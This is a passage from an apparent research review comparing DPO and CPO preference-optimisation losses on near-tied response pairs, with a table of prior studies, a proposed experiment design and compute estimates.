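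If training starts from the reference model, SAGE's first selection cannot depend on confidence. Every implicit reward is zero at that point, so both responses in every pair get the same score, and dividing by their combined length ranks the pairs from shortest to longest. SAGE's results also come from noise-contrastive alignment, a loss that scores each response separately against a reference model, so they may not carry over to CPO.

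### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the reference model's effect on near-tied pairs. The table shows which losses each used when comparing near-tied or difficult pairs with others:

| Study | How it defines a near-tied or difficult pair | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Judged quality | CPO |
| Pang and colleagues | Rating gap | DPO |
| Chen, Chen and colleagues | Likelihood under the reference model | DPO |
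| Gao and colleagues | Relative margin in held-out models | DPO |
| Wu, Cai and colleagues | Change since the reference model | Noise-contrastive alignment |

The X-ALMA experiment compares DPO and CPO, with the NLL term in both, on pairs that are often similar in wording. But it trains on the whole dataset at once and has no run with the contrastive term alone. Xu and colleagues came closest to testing a complete set of losses. On their natural translation pairs, they ran CPO, the contrastive term alone, and DPO with and without the NLL term. The contrastive term alone did worse than CPO. They did not sort the pairs by how close they were.

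The missing experiment would train the same starting model separately with four losses: DPO and the contrastive term, each with and without the NLL term. It would repeat this on equal-sized groups of near-tied, moderately separated and widely separated pairs, measuring separation first by likelihood, then by judged quality, then by wording. It would need to tune β and the learning rate separately for each loss, and to use the same weight and length treatment for the NLL term in both losses that include it.

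An experiment that sorts pairs by one property would also have to hold the others steady. Otherwise, pairs with small rating gaps might also differ more in meaning, as Pang and colleagues found. Length needs particular care because it strongly affects total likelihood. Several independent graders would measure quality better than a single rating, since their disagreement would show how random the labels are. Where the wording differs matters as well as how much it differs.

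Policy ties and reference ties coincide at the start of ordinary DPO, so separating them would require additional runs with a reference model other than the starting checkpoint. The pairs in those runs could also be sorted by relative margin.

The outcomes to record are the likelihoods of both responses in each held-out pair, the length of the model's own answers, and their quality according to a judge that did not help label the data.

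Testing every combination of four losses, three sorting criteria and three groups would take 36 runs, or 108 with three random seeds. Pang and colleagues report that training on about 60,000 pairs takes 40 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. At that rate, 108 runs on 5,000 pairs each would take about 48 GPU-hours. Trying 12 settings for each of the 36 combinations would add about 190 GPU-hours.

The algebra implies that DPO and the contrastive term should produce similar models when all the pairs in a group are nearly tied under the reference model, and that adding the NLL term to both should not make the models differ much. Pairs with nearly identical wording should usually give the same result, because few tokens contribute to the reference margin. The reference model should matter most for pairs that are tied in quality but far apart in likelihood, such as equally good answers of very different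 lengths. Training on those pairs with the contrastive term should change the length of the trained model's answers more than training with DPO does.
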